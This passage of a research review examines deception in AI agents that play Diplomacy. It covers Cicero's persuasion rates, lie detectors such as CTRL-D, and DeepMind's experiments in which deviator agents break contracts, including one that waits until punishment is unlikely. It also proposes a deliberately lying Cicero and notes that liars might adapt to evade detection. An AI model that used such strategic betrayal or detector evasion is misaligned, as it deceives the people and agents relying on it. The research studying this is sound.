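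Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that the effect of the country was 14 times as large as the effect of the messages, but this ratio is imprecise because the estimate for messages is so uncertain. At the top of that estimate's interval, meaningful talk would add 0.9 centers, a gain of almost a fifth over the average of about 4.9 centers per player (34 centers shared by seven players). The effect of the country also doesn't measure tactical skill, because all seven copies had the same planner. The experiment shows that France has a good position on the map, but not how many centers a player would gain by making better moves.

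The comparison with random messages has another difficulty, because random messages can affect play in ways that silence would not. Cicero based its forecasts partly on what other players wrote to it, so a stray promise of support from an old game could mislead the copy that received it, and the sender might gain or lose as a result.

Even a precise estimate from these games would be weak evidence about how talk affects games with people. Copies of Cicero share a planner and can predict each other fairly well without messages. They also did not model how a conversation might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so they had little to gain from being friendly to each other. People do respond to friendliness, as did the agents that imitated people in Meta's simulations.

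### How often messages changed a plan

In the games with people, the researchers measured persuasion directly. People entered their planned orders before each turn's negotiations began, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. Suppose player *i* suggests a move *a* to player *j*, whose initial plan is Iⱼ and whose final orders are Aⱼ. Then

Per(Iⱼ, *a*, Aⱼ) = 1 if *a* ∈ Aⱼ and *a* ∉ Iⱼ, and 0 otherwise

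For example, it counts as persuasion if Germany plans to send its fleet to the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it. It doesn't count if Germany had already planned to go to Sweden. An automatic detector found persuasion with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, so it was more reliable than the detector for broken commitments.

People and Cicero both attempted persuasion in about 8 percent of their messages. The last column below gives an estimate of how many moves these attempts changed over all 24 games, assuming this rate was the same for every kind of recipient.

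| Sender and recipient | Success rate per attempt | Estimated moves changed |
|---|---|---|
| Person to another person | 21.1% | 38 |
| Cicero to a person | 10.9% | 61 |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 35 |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 7.0% | 75 |

Cicero's attempts to persuade human players succeeded about half as often as humans' attempts did. But Cicero wrote so much more that it changed about 1.4 moves per game, compared with 1.1 for a human player. Both figures are low for a game of 14 turns in which each player orders several units. One well-timed support order can decide who takes a center, but such persuasion probably doesn't explain why Cicero won more than three times as often per seat as human players did.

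It isn't clear why people followed Cicero's suggestions less. Its suggestions may have been worse or badly explained, or people may have dismissed them because they came from a bot. People may also have been unusually willing to help each other against the bots. Some recorded successes may have been coincidences, since a player could enter careless orders at the start, think harder about the position, and arrive at the suggested move alone.

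Cicero's resistance to persuasion probably helped it. Its planner rejected suggestions that scored badly, however well an opponent argued for them. A human player who follows a fifth of other people's suggestions is easier to work with but may be easier to exploit.

### Influence that the measure misses

An honest message can be valuable because it stops a plan from changing. Suppose England plans to leave Germany alone but is nervous about a German fleet. Germany truthfully explains that the fleet is going to Sweden, and England keeps its original orders. Without the message, England might have attacked. The persuasion score is 0 because England did what it had already planned.

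The measure also starts over each turn. If England and Germany form an alliance in the spring, both may enter friendly orders in the fall before they exchange any messages that season. Those initial plans already reflect the spring's talk, but the measure treats them as uninfluenced. For the same reason, it would miss the effect of the excuses that Zijlstra described to Dharna and colleagues, which kept an ally who might otherwise have left.

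Cicero could benefit from reading messages as well as from sending them. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero offered England a truce, then put the chance of an English withdrawal at 85 percent if the reply was friendly and the chance of an English attack at about 90 percent if it was hostile. These forecasts helped Cicero choose its moves even if nothing it wrote changed England's mind.

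Zvi Mowshowitz, who has played Diplomacy online, argues in the essay *On the Diplomacy AI* that talk was one of Cicero's main advantages in the 2022 league. A person with five minutes per turn can write detailed messages to only a few opponents, and players take such messages as a sign that the sender wants to work with them. Cicero could write them to all six opponents. Mowshowitz considers its tactics mediocre and its strategy worse, though this judgment comes largely from one recorded game between a person and six bots.

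That game includes a good example of influence without persuasion. The human player, as Russia, had agreed with Cicero, as Austria, to keep out of Galicia. One turn, Cicero didn't answer his messages. He took the silence as a sign that Cicero was going to attack and moved into Galicia himself, which led to a war that nearly eliminated him. Cicero hadn't suggested any move, but its silence probably shaped the game more than most of its messages did.

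Mowshowitz expected Cicero to do worse with longer turns and against players who could identify it. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, turns were twice as long as in the league and people usually worked out which players were bots, but Cicero still won most of the time. This counts against the view that Cicero depended on haste and anonymity, but it is not conclusive. Ten minutes is still short for six conversations, and people faced several copies of Cicero at once and could not simply unite against one.

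### What Cicero's relatives and advice add

Meta's no-press agent, Diplodocus, used a planner similar to Cicero's but played without messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament in which two versions of Diplodocus each played 50 games, with one agent and six people in each game. The two versions averaged 27 and 26 percent of the score, about the same as Cicero's 25.8 percent in its league. However, the players were different, and nobody in the Diplodocus games could talk. A silent player in full-press Diplomacy, where the others can talk, would be at a much greater disadvantage. Still, the result makes it plausible that good moves alone could account for a margin as large as Cicero's.

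Choosing good moves here includes predicting what people are likely to do. The same tournament included DORA, an agent trained only by playing against itself, without human data. DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but against six people its average score was 13 percent, slightly below an equal share.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating the effects of messages and moves in games with people. The researchers turned Cicero into an adviser for 41 players over 12 games. Each turn, a player received suggested messages, suggested moves, both or neither, chosen at random. The researchers then compared how many supply centers players gained that turn. Players did best with both kinds of advice and benefited slightly from suggested moves alone. Suggested messages alone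 were associated with worse results.

This suggests that Cicero's words were useful mainly alongside its moves, but the test was weak. Experienced players accepted only 3.4 percent of the suggested messages and beginners 6.3 percent, so the study mostly measured the effect of reading the advice. Counting only gains made in the same turn would also miss any later benefit from trust.

One of these games shows that a good message can help a player even when Cicero doesn't suggest it. Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, Cicero suggested replies such as "I thought you were lying." Italy's player ignored them and asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy held the city.

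### An experiment that would separate honesty from skill

A better test would keep Cicero's planner and vary only the part that writes messages. An honest version would base each message on its real plan, as Meta's did. A deceptive version would do the same until it planned to attack the player it was writing to, and then write from a false, peaceful plan chosen to maximize its gain from the attack. A silent version would send nothing. Each would play one seat against six people who didn't know which version they faced, with countries assigned at random.

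Comparing the honest version with the silent one would show how much honest talk helps, and comparing it with the deceptive one would show how much lying helps or hurts. Repeating the games with a weaker planner would show the effect of tactical skill. Some players should also meet the same version repeatedly under the same name, so that its reputation could carry over between games.

The two talking versions should send similar numbers of messages, and both should have a value filter. Without one, an honest agent can send absurd messages, such as this one to France from preliminary testing, which Noam Brown showed in a Stanford lecture on Cicero: "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant." If a deceptive agent beat an agent that sent such messages, the result would show only that players should not announce their attacks so bluntly.

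Researchers should let the two versions make different moves. Successful lies would make more attacks worthwhile, and this is one of the main ways lying could help an agent win.

Making the deceptive version lie at the right times would be harder, because Cicero's value function did not take messages into account, so it could not compare the gain from a lie with the loss of trust. Brown said in the lecture that this was why the team always gave the language model the true plan, and that teaching the value function about dialogue would have required far more data and expense. Meta therefore chose honesty partly to work around a limitation. If researchers only gave the same planner the ability to lie, it would probably lie whenever that helped in the current turn. If that agent lost, it would show that careless lying hurts a player's results, but a more selective liar might still beat an honest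 player.

The experiment would also have to be large. Each version of Diplodocus had a standard error of 4 percentage points after 50 games, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points per game. With that much noise, researchers would need roughly 500 games with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between them.

Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a much smaller test of five to ten more games against people, in which Cicero could send only move content. If this restriction lowered Cicero's true chance of winning to 60 percent, Cicero would still win at least eight games out of ten about one time in six. Matching the original result would therefore be weak evidence that the restriction made no difference.

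## Detecting deceptive offers automatically

Whether a deceptive version of Cicero would beat an honest one depends partly on how often other players would detect its deception. If players, or software advising them, could reliably spot false promises, an honest agent would lose little by never making them.

### Twelve games with labeled lies

To measure lie detection, researchers need messages whose honesty they know. In Peskov and colleagues' 2020 dataset, senders labeled their own lies as they played, and recipients marked whether they suspected a lie. The players' instructions, quoted in Wongkamjan and colleagues' 2024 study of Cicero, came close to the traditional definition of a lie, so a sincere promise counts as truthful even if the player later broke it.

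The dataset covers 12 complete games and contains 842 messages marked as lies, about 5 percent of the total. In one exchange, Russia told Turkey that it would move from Ukraine to Galicia, asked for support, and marked the message as a lie. Turkey truthfully answered that it didn't mind supporting the move.

When players suspected a lie, they were right about a quarter of the time (precision 0.25), and they caught about a fifth of all lies (recall 0.20). This is roughly five times better than marking messages at random, and better than people did in the later games with Cicero.

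### Classifiers that rely mainly on wording

Peskov and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect the lies using the conversation so far and the balance of power between the two players. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that it did about as well as the players, with a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.17.

General-purpose language models were at first no better than human players at detecting lies. Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the board and the conversations from part of one game, 915 messages in all, and asked which messages were lies. GPT-4's F-score for lies works out at about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the players who had received the messages. The researchers then had GPT-3 make a first guess, GPT-4 criticize it and GPT-4 revise it. This raised the score to about 0.30, close to the 0.32 of the 2020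 classifier on the same messages. GPT-4's revisions were better when it used its own criticisms than when it used those of three tournament players, even though the players could see the orders that followed each conversation. These were 2023 models, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a very small classifier on a message's wording and a few facts about the game. They treated messages not marked as lies as unlabeled rather than true. They report a macro F-score of 0.60, the best of the seven models they tested. A macro F-score averages the F-scores for lies and truths, and it is easy to score well on truths when 95 percent of messages are true. A program that labeled every message true would have a macro score of about 0.49. If the classifier scored 0.95 on truths, its score on lies would be only 0.25.

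Wording may be a weak clue, since a liar in Diplomacy is trying to write what an honest ally would write. One message in the dataset, which its sender marked as a lie, assures another player that "every single message I've sent you all game has been truth".

### Comparing an offer with the alternatives

In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan and colleagues added a second kind of evidence, whether the offer is too good to be true. Their detector, CTRL-D, looks for messages in which player *j* asks player *i* to give a particular order. It translates each message into Abstract Meaning Representation, the notation also used in the 2024 study, and extracts the set of orders *j* wants *i* to give (âᵢ) and the set *j* promises to give in return (âⱼ).

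The detector then needs alternatives to the offer. For *i*, it draws a plan aᵢ from Cicero's own policy, as an estimate of what a good player would do without the offer. For *j*, it considers a betrayal aⱼ, a set of orders that differs from the promise. Cicero's value function estimates how well each player would do under different combinations of these orders, which gives three quantities:

Bait: U₁ = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

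Switch: U₂ = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

Edge: U₃ = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an offer if the proposer keeps its word. Switch is how much worse off the recipient is after accepting if the proposer breaks its word. Edge is what a proposer that breaks its word gains from the recipient's acceptance.

In the paper's example, Austria and Italy are allies. Austria tells Italy that Turkey is about to attack its unit in Serbia and asks Italy to support that unit. Italy's unit in Trieste could do this, but Austria really wants to take Trieste.

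| Quantity | What the detector compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's prospects if it supports Serbia or attacks Vienna, when Austria holds as promised | 0.054 |
| Switch | Italy's prospects if Austria holds or attacks Trieste, when Italy supports Serbia | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria's prospects if Italy supports Serbia or attacks Vienna, when Austria attacks Trieste | 0.011 |

The offer looks attractive to Italy, but Italy would lose almost twice as much from a betrayal as it would gain from a kept promise. Austria gains little by lying because it attacks Trieste in both cases, and the lie only keeps Italy out of Vienna.

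Finally, CTRL-D combines the three values with a numerical summary of the message's wording from the language model BERT. A small neural network turns these inputs into a probability that the message is deceptive. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on 344 messages for which experts had worked out any proposed moves by hand, plus 1,500 that a program had translated.

### Why an honest offer can look suspicious

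The three quantities measure an opportunity to deceive, which an honest offer can also create. Suppose Artemis and Calliope both plan to hunt rabbits in Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, and Artemis proposes that they both hunt stag instead. Calliope's bait is 9 − 8 = 1, her switch is 9 − 0 = 9, and Artemis's edge is 8 − 7 = 1. All three are positive, even though Artemis does best by keeping her word.

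The missing comparison is between uⱼ(âᵢ, âⱼ), the proposer's payoff from keeping its promise once the other player has accepted, and uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ), its payoff from breaking it. This would test whether the promise is self-committing. Edge is closer to a test of whether the promise is self-signaling, because it shows whether a proposer who planned to break the promise would still want the other player to believe it.

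CTRL-D's one false alarm in its main test fits this pattern. Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise.

### How well the detector works

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages from the Peskov dataset, 80 of them lies. For comparison, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, the board, the messages and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender. In one version, Llama judged directly whether the sender was being deceptive. In the other, it judged each predicted order against the conversation, and the message counted as deceptive if at least half of the orders conflicted with it.

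| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players' own suspicions | 0.252 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 2020 classifier | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama, comparison with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected translations | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |
| CTRL-D on messages that propose moves | 0.868 | 0.413 | 0.560 |

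CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, but missed the other 61 lies. Llama's direct judgment caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5 percent of all messages. Llama often treated Cicero's predicted orders as the only ones an honest sender could give, although a player usually has several reasonable options.

The precision of 0.95 is impressive but uncertain. With only 20 flagged messages, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to nearly 1. The training and test messages also came from the same 12 games, so the network may have learned how particular liars write. The published comparison leaves out the same network without the three values, so it is unclear how much Cicero's value function contributed.

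The precision of 0.868 in the last row of the table requires at least 33 correct flags, more than CTRL-D made in the full test even with corrected translations. The figures in that row therefore seem to come from a different set of messages, which may partly explain the rise in recall.

A second test used games from webDiplomacy.net, where nobody had labeled the lies. CTRL-D flagged 1.4 percent of the messages, and human reviewers judged 73 percent of those to be deceptive. Llama's comparison with predicted orders flagged 6.6 percent, and the reviewers judged 28 percent of those to be deceptive. The reviewers compared what senders had promised with their final orders, so they were identifying broken commitments, not necessarily lies. They checked only flagged messages, so the test can't show how many lies CTRL-D missed.

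Nearly all of the 13 million messages in this collection must be from people. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe it as including both humans and Cicero, but Cicero sent only 5,277 messages in its league. The test therefore provides evidence about human promises, but almost none about how well CTRL-D would catch an AI agent.

CTRL-D is meant to warn players during a game so that they stop and reconsider a suspicious offer. The researchers call this "friction". They tested CTRL-D only on recorded games and left a trial with live players for later. Players might ignore the warnings, or they might start trusting every message that comes without one, even though most lies don't trigger a warning.

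### Lies that the detector cannot check

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could translate into moves. The other 20 had translation errors. Correcting those errors by hand raised the number of lies caught from 19 to only 24.

Wongkamjan and colleagues linked only a third of the dataset's lies to moves, but that count is rough because they sorted the lies by keyword. They categorized a message containing "support" or "attack" as a deceptive move, and one containing "sorry" could count as a false excuse. More than half of the lies contained none of the keywords, including "I can settle for survival. Deal."

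False claims about other players are particularly hard to detect. In the message that caused the false alarm, Germany also told Russia that Austria had asked for help putting pressure on Warsaw. If Germany had invented this request, none of its own orders would have contradicted it. The value function could estimate how much an Austrian attack would hurt Russia, but not whether Austria had asked for help. The formulas also compare orders for a single turn, so they are of little use against a player who offers a long alliance and plans to break it in two years.

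The main obstacle to using this method outside Diplomacy is obtaining a value function, which estimates what each action is worth. Cicero's came from extensive self-play in a game with fixed rules and a known score. Someone buying a house or negotiating a trade agreement has no comparable way to estimate what each side would gain from each possible betrayal. Wongkamjan and colleagues say the method needs such estimates as well as recorded actions and dialogue, and they suggest trying it next in Avalon, a game in which players with hidden loyalties propose teams for quests.

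*AVCORP* (2026) studies Avalon but addresses a different shortage, the lack of labeled examples of deception. It assigns each speaker a tactic, such as "Aggressive Misdirection", and has a language model write the players' discussions, so the researchers know which tactic each speaker was supposed to use. A detector trained on such dialogue may learn how a language model portrays a liar, which may differ from how people lie when they want to win.

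Another way to get reliable labels is to use a task with a known right answer. In one test in *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of how language models come to deceive, a guide sees a whole maze and recommends a direction to an explorer who sees only part of it. The advice counts as deceptive if the recommended direction is not on a shortest path. The guide is told which directions are on a shortest path, so a wrong recommendation is unlikely to be an honest mistake. Diplomacy rarely has such a clear standard for judging advice, because several moves may be reasonable and the best one depends on what the other players do.

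### Whether detection would make lying unprofitable

Suppose a lie gains *G* if the victim believes it and costs *L* if the victim is warned, because the victim defends and stops cooperating. If a detector catches a share *r* of lies, lying stops paying when

*r* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *G*

At CTRL-D's recall of 0.238, the loss from being caught would have to be more than 3.2 times the gain from a successful lie to make lying a net loss on average. If players relied on their own suspicions, it would have to be more than 3.9 times the gain. If players and CTRL-D caught lies independently, together they would catch about 39 percent, and the threshold would fall to 1.5 times the gain.

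False alarms matter just as much to an honest player. Llama, judging messages directly, flagged about 55 percent of lies but also 45 percent of true messages, so a player who followed its warnings would distrust honest allies almost as often as liars. CTRL-D flagged one of the 920 true messages, so an honest agent would almost never lose an ally to a false alarm.

Liars would probably adapt. They could make vague assurances instead of explicit offers, or use their own value function to find false offers that look less tempting. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that detection research may help future systems hide deception better. Liars may also start with an advantage. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the hidden-role game Among Us, cites earlier findings that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

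## Whether punishing broken agreements makes honesty pay

Players can punish a false promise even if they didn't detect it in advance. Once everyone reveals their orders, the victim can see who broke an agreement and respond for the rest of the game. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested whether such responses make honesty the better strategy. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), they ran many thousands of games between programs with equal tactical skill that treated agreements differently.

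### Contracts as restrictions on moves

The team began with a no-press Diplomacy agent trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning. Its policy network gives a probability to each possible set of orders, and its value function estimates each player's chance of winning. To choose its orders, the agent samples candidates from the policy, simulates what the other players might do, and picks the candidate with the highest average value. The team kept both networks fixed in every experiment, so no agent could win more by becoming a better tactician.

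These agents did not negotiate in English. They agreed on contracts that restrict what each side may do in the coming turn. A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair

D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the set of orders that *i* may still give and Rⱼ is the set that *j* may still give. A player breaks the contract by giving orders outside its set. In one of the paper's examples, Red agrees not to move from the Ruhr to Burgundy and to move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green agrees to move from Brest to Gascony.

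The researchers tested two procedures for reaching agreements. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible contract is peace, which forbids each side from moving into a province the other occupies, entering or holding one of the other's supply centers, or helping anyone else do so. It takes effect only if both players propose it. Each agent simulates the coming turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if that gives it a better chance of winning.

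Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists every order that both sides will give. Each agent offers one contract to each of the other six, then chooses one contract from those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal if they choose the same contract. They can also say that they would accept either of the contracts they offered each other, and if they rank these differently, one is picked at random. Each agent can make only one deal per turn, so agents compete for partners, and a greedy offer will probably lose to a rival's.

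### Choosing a deal

An agent therefore needs to find contracts that are good for itself and that the other side will also want. Kramár and colleagues used the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from game theory. If two players can expect *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ without a deal, they should choose the deal (*d*₁, *d*₂) with the highest value of

(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰)⁺ × (*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰)⁺

The plus signs mean that a loss counts as zero, so a deal that harms either side scores nothing.

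Suppose that without a deal England has a 10 percent chance of winning and Germany a 15 percent chance, and that they are considering three contracts.

| Contract | England's chance | Germany's chance | England's gain × Germany's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0010 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.0020 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016 |

The formula picks B. Contract A has the largest total gain, but nearly all of it goes to England, so Germany has little reason to accept.

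Nash's formula is the only one that satisfies a certain set of conditions for a fair bargain. It never picks a deal when another would be better for both sides. If the possible deals are symmetric, it gives both sides the same gain. The choice doesn't depend on the units each side uses to measure its gains. For example, doubling all of Germany's figures would double every product in the table, so B would still have the highest.

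The result depends on what each side could get elsewhere. If France offers Germany a contract that would raise Germany's chance of winning to 0.19, Germany has no reason to accept A, and its gain from B shrinks to 0.01. The products for A, B and C are now 0, 0.0004 and 0.0008, so C is the best deal, and England has to offer more to keep Germany as a partner. DeepMind's agents estimated these alternatives by simulating the bargaining among all seven players. They could consider only a sample of contracts, because a player can have from 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ legal sets of orders in a turn.

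### When agents have to keep their contracts

Contracts were binding in the first experiment. They were also binding in the 2017 Diplomacy competition for negotiating programs that Tan (2019) describes in *Agent Madoff*, so Tan's agent could not break its agreements.

DeepMind's negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the otherwise identical silent agents they played against under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each then had more possible partners. If the 2.49 figure comes from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, and every game had one winner, the silent agent won about 6 percent of the time and each negotiator about 16 percent. An equal share is 14 percent, so the high ratio mostly reflects how badly a player does when it cannot make deals and the other six can.

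This effect is much larger than the one Wongkamjan and colleagues found when they let some copies of Cicero talk and kept the others silent. One likely reason is that a binding contract lets two players coordinate exactly, while a message from Cicero left its partner to guess whether Cicero would follow through.

### What an agent gains by breaking its contracts

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. These deviators negotiated exactly as the honest agents did and differed only in how they then chose their orders.

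A Simple Deviator ignores the contract and gives the orders it would have given without a deal, without considering what its partner has promised. It still won significantly more often than honest agents, presumably because its partners remained bound by the contract. A partner that has agreed to peace, for instance, will not attack, even to defend itself by striking first.

A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, then finds its own best orders with and without the contract's restrictions. If the unrestricted orders have a higher value, even slightly, it breaks the contract. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest agents. An agent that won three times as often as each of six others would win a third of all games.

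Cicero chose its orders in a similar way, but gave slightly more weight to orders that matched what it had said. Neither agent had to plan a betrayal while negotiating. DeepMind's result shows how much an agent can gain from this behavior against partners that keep their word and never react when others break theirs.

### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues modeled two ways that honest Diplomacy players react to a broken contract. The milder agents, called Binary Negotiators, refuse all further deals with a player that has broken a contract with them. The harsher ones, called Sanctioning Agents, also try to make that player lose. Both kinds keep their own contracts, and both continue the punishment until the end of the game.

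Before a betrayal, a Sanctioning Agent chooses the orders that give it the best chance of winning, Vᵢ. After player *j* breaks a contract with it, it chooses the orders with the highest value of

Vᵢ − α × Vⱼ

The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to lowering the deviator's chance of winning, relative to raising its own. At 0, the agent doesn't sanction at all. The researchers used 1, which weights the two goals equally.

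Suppose England has broken a contract with Germany. If Germany strengthens its own position, it will have a 20 percent chance of winning and England will have 25 percent. If Germany attacks England instead, its own chance will fall by three percentage points to 17 percent, and England's will fall by ten to 15 percent. An ordinary agent would strengthen its position because 0.20 is more than 0.17. A Sanctioning Agent subtracts England's chance from its own, and would attack because 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02 is more than 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05.

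Shunning greatly reduced Conditional Deviators' advantage, but when there were only a few Binary Negotiators, the deviators could still win more often than they did. Sanctioning worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. The defenders also kept the benefits of negotiation because they treated each other exactly as the original honest agents did.

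The effect of sanctioning depends on how many players do it, because a Sanctioning Agent punishes only players who break agreements with it. A single deviator among six Sanctioning Agents soon has several enemies, but a single Sanctioning Agent among six deviators soon has several players to punish, and it lowers its own chances by trying to lower all of theirs.

### A deviator that waits for the right moment

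The Conditional Deviator is easy to deter because it will start a feud early in the game for a tiny gain. For a fairer test of sanctioning, Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator that takes the punishment into account. It keeps every contract until a good opportunity arises, then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

The agent looks for a turn in which the immediate gain from breaking the contract, φ, is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate, ψ, is below another. To calculate ψ, the agent considers the position after the betrayal and finds the strongest of its contract partners. It then takes the smaller of that partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of all the players outside the partnership.

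If England would have a 60 percent chance of winning after the betrayal, Germany 5 percent and everyone else 35 percent, ψ is 0.05, because Germany is too weak to do much harm. If Germany would instead have 30 percent and everyone else 10 percent, ψ is 0.10. Germany is strong in this case, but it is England's only serious rival and would try to stop England even without the betrayal. In a more even position, where England and Germany have 20 percent each, ψ is 0.20, and England has more to lose from a feud.

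The researchers tried a range of thresholds. For each combination, they ran more than 40,000 games in which one Learned Deviator played six Sanctioning Agents. These results are for the best thresholds.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent in wins | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
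| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Deviator's win rate in games with a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The deviator's edge of 1.7 percent is very small. If every game has a winner, the deviator wins about 14.5 percent of games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.2 percent. Even this difference may be partly luck, because the ratio of win rates has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 40,000 independent games, and choosing the best of many combinations tends to exaggerate that combination's advantage. An agent that always keeps its agreements therefore does practically as well against this population as one that has optimized when to break them.

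The win rate of about 53 percent in games with a betrayal is misleading as evidence that deception helps. The Learned Deviator attacks only when its partners can do little about it, which is usually when it is already ahead, so it would have won many of those games anyway.

Kramár and colleagues describe communication in these games as almost entirely truthful. That is a fair description of the agreements, but the agent that made them was only waiting for a chance to betray someone. It broke two or three promises in a thousand, a lower rate than any group of human players has achieved, so an observer counting them could easily take it for an honest agent that sometimes makes mistakes. The untrustworthy candidate in Salonen and Wiberg's model similarly behaves well until the last periods. The researchers note that some human players also keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late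 in the game.

### Who pays for the punishment

In the example above, Germany gave up three percentage points to punish England. An agent that cared only about winning would not have, because the betrayal had already happened. The threat deters England only if Germany will carry it out even at a loss.

In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a blog post about the study, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn that cooperation could gradually erode if agents kept learning, because those that sanctioned might find that they won more often by ignoring betrayals or committing some themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium, meaning that an agent could gain a little by changing its strategy. The experiments avoided this problem because the team programmed the agents to sanction and did not let them unlearn it.

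Game theorists call a player who leaves the burden of punishing cheats to others a second-order free rider. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, gives the example of a player that always cooperates, even with cheats. Such a player looks perfectly honest but makes cheating more rewarding for everyone else. If enough of DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents became forgiving, the Conditional Deviator would again win two or three times as often as the forgiving agents.

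As long as betrayals are rare, agents have little incentive to stop punishing them, because a willingness to punish doesn't disadvantage an agent that has nobody to punish. But for the same reason, agents could lose that willingness without any visible effect until another agent broke an agreement.

People often punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off, and in experiments this tends to raise cooperation. Whether language-model agents would do the same is less clear. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had such agents deliberate about the rules for their own group in 30 trials. The agents proposed many penalties, all to be imposed by a central authority. They never proposed a rule under which one agent would give up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent running on the model Mixtral decided against punishing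 anyone because it "may initiate a cycle of retaliation".

Punishment can also reduce cooperation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a pool that benefits everyone. For four of nine models, players contributed less in the final round when they could pay to punish each other. These experiments concern low contributions, not broken promises, so they are only indirect evidence about Diplomacy. Still, they suggest that designers who want agents to punish each other may have to build in that behavior, as DeepMind did.

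### Punishing breaches in ordinary language

DeepMind's agents could always tell whether someone had broken a contract, because the contract listed the permitted orders, everyone saw the actual orders, and a program could compare the two without error. Earlier Diplomacy programs had a similar advantage, because many of them negotiated in DAIDE, a formal notation for proposing moves and alliances. When players negotiate in ordinary English, they can disagree about what somebody promised or whether they promised anything.

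A false accusation does lasting harm when agents hold grudges. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector for broken commitments wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of honest messages. Meta reports that Cicero sent its six opponents an average of 130 messages per game in the 2022 league, or about 22 each. At that rate, if errors were independent, an opponent who relied on the detector would wrongly accuse an honest partner in about one game in twelve (1 − 0.996²² = 0.084). An honest player who wrote that often to six such opponents would be wrongly punished by at least one of them in about 41 percent of games. A Sanctioning Agent that used this detector would therefore need to forgive a first offense or wait for clearer evidence, and deviators could exploit either.

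Players can also avoid punishment by making excuses. Zijlstra saw Cicero claim that it had read an ally's message too late. This excuse often worked on people, but it would have had no effect on a Sanctioning Agent. Some excuses are true, though, and a rule that ignores all of them will punish players for accidents. DeepMind's contracts also gave agents no way to withdraw honestly by telling a partner before the deadline that their plans had changed, so the experiments can't show whether sanctions would encourage players to give such notice.

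Agents may not agree on what counts as a promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that some language models act as if an announced plan is binding, while others do not. If one agent punishes another for departing from a plan that the other never regarded as a commitment, the two may end up in a feud although neither tried to cheat.

Having a third party interpret the agreement might solve part of this problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a two-player game in which agents cross a board of colored squares and use a chip of the right color for each step. On some boards, each player needs two chips from the other to reach its goal. Players could promise to use their own chips for each other's steps, but on average they failed to keep these promises 32 percent of the time, either by choice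 or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for one of the smaller Qwen models.

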